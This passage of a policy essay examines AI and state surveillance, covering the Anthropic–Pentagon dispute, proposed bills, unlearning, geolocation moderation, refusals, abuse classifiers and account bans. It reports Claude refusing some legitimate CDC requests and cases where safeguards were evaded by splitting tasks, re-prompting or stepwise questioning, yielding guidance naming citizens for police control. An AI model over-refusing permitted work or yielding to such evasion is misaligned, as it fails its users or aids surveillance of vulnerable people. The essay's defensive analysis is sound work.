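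The majority on the Washington court took the fear of hidden restrictions more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The fear has some basis, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody showed that Anthropic had intended this, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. But an analyst might not notice a subtler failure, such as a model leaving some records out of a search. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which reduces this risk but cannot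 eliminate it.

The courts also gave different causes for the designation. Judge Lin concluded that the government would not have acted as it did without Anthropic's public criticism. The Washington judges attributed the designation to the company's refusal to accept the contract terms, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The difference matters to other suppliers. A company that refuses terms and explains why risks only losing the sale if the government may not punish public criticism, but it could lose much more if the refusal itself can justify treating it as a security risk. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

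In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Unless a higher court overturns it, Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban on federal use and from Hegseth's contractor boycott.

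Neither lawsuit concerns whether the military may lawfully use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. If Anthropic won both, it could do business with the government again, but the Pentagon could still choose suppliers with looser terms.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon objected on practical grounds that it could not plan operations around a supplier's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. His memo described the idea as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in an emergency would have good reason to object to phoning a software company.

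Amodei replied that military decisions belong to the military and that the two bans concerned broad categories of use, not particular operations. That distinction holds in most cases. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, does not affect how a navy moves its ships. But in borderline cases somebody has to decide whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance, and if that person works for the supplier, the supplier has some say over an operation.

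The objection in principle is that private companies have no democratic authority. Voters can replace a president and members of Congress, but not Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces do. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help with a lawful mission that most citizens support.

Anthropic's side answers that any seller may set terms. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. A refusal limits only the company's own product and leaves the government free to do the same thing by other means. This argument would be weaker if one company controlled the technology, or if all the leading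 companies refused together, because their terms would then work like a law that nobody had voted for. Eight other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon, so Anthropic did not have that power.

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. That objection would justify the Pentagon in no longer buying from Anthropic, but it does not by itself justify forbidding a contractor's accounting department from using Claude.

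The "any lawful use" standard also gives the public less control than Hegseth's argument implies. Congress never voted to let the military buy Americans' location records in bulk. Agencies decided they could buy them because no statute clearly forbade it, and government lawyers often make such judgments in secret. In the Washington case, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, filed a brief describing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Under "any lawful use", the government's own lawyers would usually be the first, and perhaps the only, people to decide what a model may do with that data.

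Amodei's second argument did not depend on the law. He told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An analyst who asked about one suspect might also receive files on the suspect's neighbours and children. The manufacturer is well placed to judge this risk and needs no democratic authority to warn a customer about it. But if unreliability were the only problem, the ban should end once the model improved. Amodei described autonomous weapons this way, saying they might one day prove critical for defence. But he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would still apply to a better model.

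### What a company can check on a classified network

Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. If an analyst had run the naval base search on Claude Gov, the company could have learned of it only from the Pentagon, a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist. Microsoft was in a similar position with the Israeli archive, but it had billing records and correspondence that showed what its customer was buying.

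An AI company can get into trouble just for asking about the military's use of its model. After an Anthropic executive spoke to a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation, Michael's memo treated the conversation as further evidence of hostility. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop the operation.

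OpenAI says it can enforce its limits better. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own classifiers and can update them. Employees with security clearances help the government use the models, and the company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

A classifier that checks the prompts is an improvement over a policy nobody can monitor. It would probably flag a request to list everyone who attended a demonstration. The naval base search would be harder to classify, because a table of device numbers, coordinates and times may not show whether the government bought the records, seized them under a warrant or collected them abroad. An agency could also trace the phones with ordinary software and give the model only the resulting addresses to summarise.

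Cleared employees might know where the data came from, but they generally could not describe a classified programme to the public or to colleagues without clearance. If they objected and OpenAI did nothing, outsiders might never find out. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled explanations in the week after the deal raised more questions. OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, which do not specify who decides whether a disputed search is a breach.

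Anthropic cannot see whether Pentagon analysts follow its usage policy, and the Pentagon can test Claude but cannot fully inspect how the model reaches its answers. Both therefore had to rely on trust, which had largely disappeared by March 2026.

### Bills that would replace contract terms

An act of Congress could bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied its AI. It would also apply to open-weight models and to analysts who used no AI.

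Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill would turn Anthropic's contract term into a legal duty and answer the objection that a company was making policy. Lawmakers would still have to define "mass" and decide whether the term covers analysis of data the military already holds. A rule requiring a specific legal reason for each person profiled would prohibit the 40,000 files in the naval base example, but a rule against "deliberate" surveillance might not.

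The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which covers purchased records, would apply earlier, when agencies acquire the data. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never took it up. The bill would stop the counterintelligence office from buying records of the movements of two million phones to avoid getting a warrant. It would do less about information that agencies had collected lawfully for another purpose, which a model could search just as easily. Proposals to require warrants for searches of Section 702 data would not fill that gap, because they concern intercepted communications.

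Congress could also give inspectors access that suppliers lack. An inspector general with the right clearance can demand the logs of a classified system, question the analysts and check whether their searches were legal. The logs would need to be complete, and the FBI's were not, since nobody counted the searches made with its filtering tool.

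## Whether AI companies can restrict the capabilities themselves

Anthropic's contractual ban on mass surveillance depended on the Pentagon's cooperation, because the company could not see what analysts typed. If the model were unable to do the surveillance work, Anthropic would not need to see it. Four questions help in judging this kind of restriction, as well as refusals, bans and laws: whether it stops the surveillance, how much it hinders legitimate users, whether a determined state can evade it, and whether anyone has measured its effect.

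### Removing a function or a body of knowledge

Face search is the easiest function to leave out because it needs a separate part, a database of named faces. OpenAI's refusal to let ChatGPT name faces disadvantaged blind users, but ChatGPT remained useful. Transcription has no such part. The same network turns a lecture into subtitles and an intercepted call into text, and a developer can't tell from the sound who recorded it or why. A developer could leave out a dialect, such as Palestinian Arabic, but that would deprive Palestinians of subtitles and dictation, and Unit 8200 could still train its own models on intercepted calls.

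Summarising is even harder to remove. A model that can answer questions about a long document can also summarise it, since the user only has to ask for the main points. The developer could prevent this only by making the model bad at reading, which would also stop it from checking a contract or explaining a doctor's letter.

Developers can also filter the training data to keep a model from learning about a subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts about biological weapons. The resulting models knew little about the subject, even after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. But they could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Someone building a weapon may not have that information, whereas a surveillance agency already has the calls, posts or visa files it wants analysed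 and puts them in the prompt.

Filtering training data could do more against models that identify people from memory, as three open-weight models did in Wen and Li's experiment. Leaving out pages about private individuals would probably make such identifications rarer with little effect on other users, but an agent with a web browser could still find the pages.

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training, usually by training the model further until its answers on the chosen subject become useless. In 2024, a team led by Jakub Łucki found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that one leading method had suppressed. These experiments tested dangerous technical knowledge, so they don't show how much unlearning would hinder surveillance.

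### Giving less precise locations

A developer can also keep a function but limit its precision, for example by letting a model name the country where a photograph was taken but not the street. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a second model, a moderator, which checks each reply before the user sees it. An administrator or the photograph's owner chooses how much to protect. If the setting protects the city, the moderator should allow "United States" but block a reply that connects the area code on a food truck with New Orleans.

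The researchers tested moderators on conversations in which people questioned GPT-4V about everyday photographs. They scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4V and specially trained moderators scored about 0.8 at blocking replies that revealed a country, city or neighbourhood. If precision and recall were both 0.8, a moderator would let through one in five of the replies it should block, and one in five of its blocks would be unnecessary. Names of buildings and restaurants were harder to protect, although special training helped.

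Users can combine the remaining clues with other tools, so Mendes and colleagues entered what the moderated conversations still revealed into a mapping service. When GPT-4V was the moderator and was set to withhold the city, the service located 3% of the photographs to within 20 kilometres. This protects one person well, but at the same rate an agency with ten million photographs could locate 300,000 of them that closely.

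A fixed limit also withholds harmless answers, such as the location of a famous landmark. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, therefore had people decide how much a model should reveal about each of 1,200 photographs. For a political protest the right answer was not to name even the country, and for a landmark it could be the exact place. They then tested 14 models, including these five:

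| Model | Revealed too much | Withheld too much | Located within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 34.0% | 22.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 10.1% |

No model consistently revealed the right amount of information. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom revealed too much, but it withheld too much for about four in ten photographs. o3 matched the human judgements most often, but only 49.7% of the time.

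These figures come from a single direct question. Yang and colleagues also tried asking for the country first, then the city and then the exact place. Asked this way, o3 gave an exact location for 97% of the photographs that people had apparently not taken to show their location, compared with 35% for the direct question. A prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards produced an exact location for only 17%, so the safeguards worked much better against an obvious attack than in an ordinary conversation.

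Newer work tries to make the model itself choose the right level. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally before it writes an answer. For one small model, a simple formula applied to these numbers predicted the right level for 59% of photographs, while the model's own answers matched it for only 40%. The researchers use such a prediction to adjust the model as it writes:

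new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

The direction comes from comparing answers that reveal different amounts. One direction makes the model reveal less, and another makes it reveal more.

The method raised the share of answers at the right level from 39% to 54% for an open-weight Llama model, with only modest changes in general ability. But the model still revealed too much about 53% of the photographs whose location it should have withheld, down from 84%. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also leave out the adjustment or apply the more revealing direction to every photograph.

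The owner of a photograph can protect it without the developer's help. *GeoCloak* (2026) describes software that finds a revealing detail in a picture and removes it, replaces it or adds something misleading. The software reduced the share of photographs that o3 placed on the right street from 13.4% to 3.1%, and in the right city from 28.6% to 9.4%. Adding random noise hardly helped. The test favoured the software, which had used o3 to plan its edits. People must also edit their pictures before posting them, so the method cannot protect photographs that an agency has already collected.

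Making a chatbot's location answers less precise mainly protects people from strangers and stalkers who use an ordinary chatbot, since a police force can buy GeoSpy instead. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* includes tracking and gendered threats among the risks of AI geolocation.

Limits on bulk use would restrict how many requests a customer can send. The S2T customer's method would need 40,000 requests to sort a million posts. At a limit of 1,000 requests a day, this would take 40 days on one account or one day on 40 accounts. The limit would hinder a shop that sorts customer complaints but would barely affect a programmer who needs a few hundred answers to build a surveillance platform.

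### Usage policies and refusals

A developer can instead keep the function and prohibit particular uses. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, including scoring or building dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. *Usage policy update* explains that Anthropic rewrote its rules for law enforcement in 2025 because exceptions for office tools and data analysis had made them hard to understand. The company kept its restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy, so the policy evidently affected some customers who wanted to comply.

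The rules for AI agents are more specific. Anthropic forbids customers to use agents to track people's online activity or movements without notice or consent, to compile profiles based on sensitive characteristics, or to use face recognition software or websites. These rules avoid arguments about how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass". But read literally, they could also forbid a journalist to use an agent to monitor a minister's public statements. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The revision clarifies that the prohibitions do not exclude any whole industry, so a security company can still be a customer if its use complies.

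Published tests reveal little about how well models follow such rules. In 2025, OpenAI tested whether its models refused to name people from their faces, but those tests don't measure how often a model will sort posts by political loyalty or design a watch list. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant left out the face tests. Hussain and Vincent tested surveillance requests more directly and received substantive guidance for more than half of them.

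Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian user who built spyware and fake login pages, a case it calls GTG-30006. Claude's safeguards worked less well when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. The refusal rate excludes requests whose harm was not obvious.

Refusals were uneven in China too. Claude first refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but after further prompting it wrote the guidance naming ten citizens for police control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Claude would not help the user seeking informants in Syria with covert interrogation or with creating fake personas on a large scale, but it did translate the recruitment messages. Claude therefore refused some of the most extreme requests but still did much of the routine work.

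### Finding a few abusive requests among millions

A developer can add a classifier to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse. Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are abusive, and the classifier catches 99% of abusive requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 100 × 99% = 99

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 1% = about 100,000

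Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would turn away 100,000 legitimate ones to stop 99. Having employees review each alarm for one minute instead would take almost 1,700 hours.

*GeoSAFE* (2025) reports error rates for a classifier that detects unsafe questions about locations. It missed 4.6% of unsafe questions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of safe ones, with an F1 score of 97%. In the example above, these rates would produce 95 true alarms and 40,000 false ones. The F1 score looks much better than this because unsafe questions are far more common in the test set than they would be among ordinary users' requests.

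Judging whole accounts helps because abusers often send several suspicious requests. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of these accounts each send ten abusive requests. An ordinary account will receive one false flag on average. The company could investigate only accounts with at least six flags:

| What the company investigates | Abusive cases found | Innocent cases flagged |
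|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 99 requests | About 100,000 requests |
| Accounts with six or more flags | 10 accounts | About 53 accounts |

Employees can examine 63 accounts carefully and see how a user's requests fit together, such as those for a map, a voice matcher and a connection to a national identity register.

The calculation assumes that false flags occur independently, but a researcher who studies police surveillance may trigger the classifier every day and look worse than a real abuser. The method also fails if an abuser spreads the work over many accounts. The user in GTG-30006 had free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, so investigators had to connect the accounts to see the whole project.

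### Bans, identity checks and shared warnings

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because a spammer may not bother to appeal and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot instead. The ban total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many banned users were conducting surveillance.

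A ban is more useful if other companies learn about it. Anthropic shares indicators, such as account names and server addresses, that other companies can look for on their own systems. In one case, a tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban helped Anthropic find a political influence operation in Kenya. That operation didn't involve surveillance, but the same kind of sharing could expose a surveillance vendor that moves from ChatGPT to Claude. Sharing could also spread mistakes if one company wrongly labels a human rights researcher as a spy and others copy the label.

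Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes how flagged users submit an identity document and a selfie to the company Persona, which measures their face and compares it with the document. This should deter some anonymous abusers, but an intelligence service can use a contractor with a genuine passport, and a thief can avoid the check by using someone else's account. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

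The checks are also a privacy risk for the people they are meant to protect. An Iranian dissident who uses Claude to translate documents may be unwilling to send a passport and face scan to an American company. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected to handing over their identity documents.

Using a classifier to scan every customer's prompts meets the definition of mass surveillance, even if the purpose is to prevent abuse, because it analyses a whole population without individual suspicion. Governments can also ask for what the company stores, and Anthropic accepts legal requests for users' content and account records. A company can reduce the risk by quickly deleting unflagged conversations and letting employees read only those that software has flagged. But quick deletion leaves less evidence for investigators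 trying to reconstruct a project that took months.

A developer can also reserve risky functions for approved customers. Anthropic's revised policy includes a Cyber Verification Program for security research that could help both attackers and defenders. A similar programme could give newsrooms precise photo locations and ordinary users only the city. But approval must depend on what customers will do as well as who they are, because a secret police force can easily prove that it is a government agency.

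### What open-weight models change

All these account-level measures work only if the customer uses the developer's servers, so an agency can avoid them by running an open-weight model itself. Some banned or frustrated Claude users have already switched to such models, and Mali's platform kept running after the consultant was banned because it used local models.

The agency loses a little quality by using an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap varies by task. In photo tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick placed 10% of pictures within a kilometre of their true location after one direct question, compared with 29% for GPT-5. With step-by-step questions, Llama reached 22% and GPT-5 reached 31%.

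Most surveillance tasks don't need the best model. Axios reported that none of the surveillance cases Anthropic found involved its most powerful models. A moderately capable model can translate, transcribe and sort posts. A stronger model matters more for engineering a national platform or searching the web for hours. Withholding the strongest models may therefore slow the construction of a surveillance system more than its daily operation.

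A developer could withhold a model's weights. It could then see users' requests and accounts, but hospitals and newspapers could not run the model on their own computers to process confidential records. The developer could not recall models that people have already downloaded, and a rival in another country might release its own.

Some deanonymisation tools are also hard to restrict because they use models that cannot reply with a refusal. Lermen and colleagues' matching system used embedding models, which return only lists of numbers. A company could put a classifier in front of a hosted embedding model, but the input might be just a short summary of someone's job and hobbies, much like the text a recruitment website compares with vacancies.

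### Laws on uses and data

A law can forbid a use of software no matter which program carries it out. The European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as someone's race, religion or political opinions.

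Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

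Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines are harder to collect from foreign companies. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 under an older privacy law, the company replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out many of the agencies most likely to conduct mass surveillance. It also allows police to search recorded footage for faces under stricter conditions. Some of these conditions were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The biometric bans do not cover using people's written posts to sort them by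 their politics, because written text is not biometric data.

Limits on data sales apply earlier, before anyone uses AI to analyze the data. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has generally barred brokers from selling the precise locations of more than 1,000 American devices to buyers linked to China, Russia or four other countries. Because the rule defines bulk data by a numerical threshold, it avoids the dispute over the word "mass" in Anthropic's terms. It does not stop American agencies from buying the same records. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop them from buying certain data.

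Data laws can also hinder fraud investigators, some of whom use purchased records, and an exception for them could give other agencies a way to get the data. A rule on buying data won't stop a state that intercepts calls itself and doesn't need a broker, or a security service that ignores its country's courts.

### Whether to act on the model at all

| Measure | Effect on surveillance | Cost to legitimate users | How a state could get round it | What researchers or companies have measured |
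|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out face search | Prevents casual searches with a chatbot | Blind users lose a useful function | Buy a dedicated system | Refusal rates |
| Filtering or unlearning | Little, if the agency supplies the records | Gaps in the model's knowledge | Put the missing facts in the prompt | Effects on hazardous technical knowledge |
| Less precise locations | Fewer exact addresses | Some harmless places withheld | Buy a specialist tool | Error rates on photographs |
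| Refusals | Stop some openly harmful requests | Some legitimate research blocked | Use another model | Isolated tests and cases |
| Account enforcement | Ends access to one hosted model | Wrongful bans, monitoring of everyone | Run a local model | Numbers of bans and appeals |
| Bans on particular uses | Can stop agencies that obey the law | Some lawful investigations become harder | Use an exemption | Fines, more easily than prevented surveillance |
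| Limits on data sales | Remove one source of records | Some fraud checks lose data | Collect the data directly | Compliance, if regulators inspect brokers |

Opponents of restricting models can point to the fourth column, where every row shows another route for a state that wants surveillance. A deaf student or small newspaper, however, may have no substitute for a restricted function. Restrictions could also favour governments, which would still have specialist tools that the public can't use to investigate the state. A company that monitors users to prevent abuse also collects records that a government may later demand.

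The argument against restricting capabilities is strongest for general functions such as transcription. It is weaker for specific requests to profile dissidents, since refusing them inconveniences few legitimate users. The argument also depends on every agency being as capable as Unit 8200. A small police force may have no engineer who can install a local model, and a contractor may abandon a project if each new account is banned within a week. Nobody has measured how often restrictions make users give up, because developers usually can't track users after banning them.

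Model-level measures can also apply where laws have little influence. Anthropic can close a Malian consultant's account without asking the government, even though a court in Mali may be unable to make the intelligence service follow its own warrant rules. Account enforcement can also give the public evidence, as it did about Lakana 360.

For governments that obey their courts, legal restrictions on data and use reach further than a developer's limits on capabilities, because they still apply when an agency changes supplier. A developer may help most there by keeping precise, auditable records for customers and inspectors, so that a supervisor can see which people a model searched for and under what authority. These records would need strong protection, since a log of everyone an agency has investigated would be valuable to a thief.
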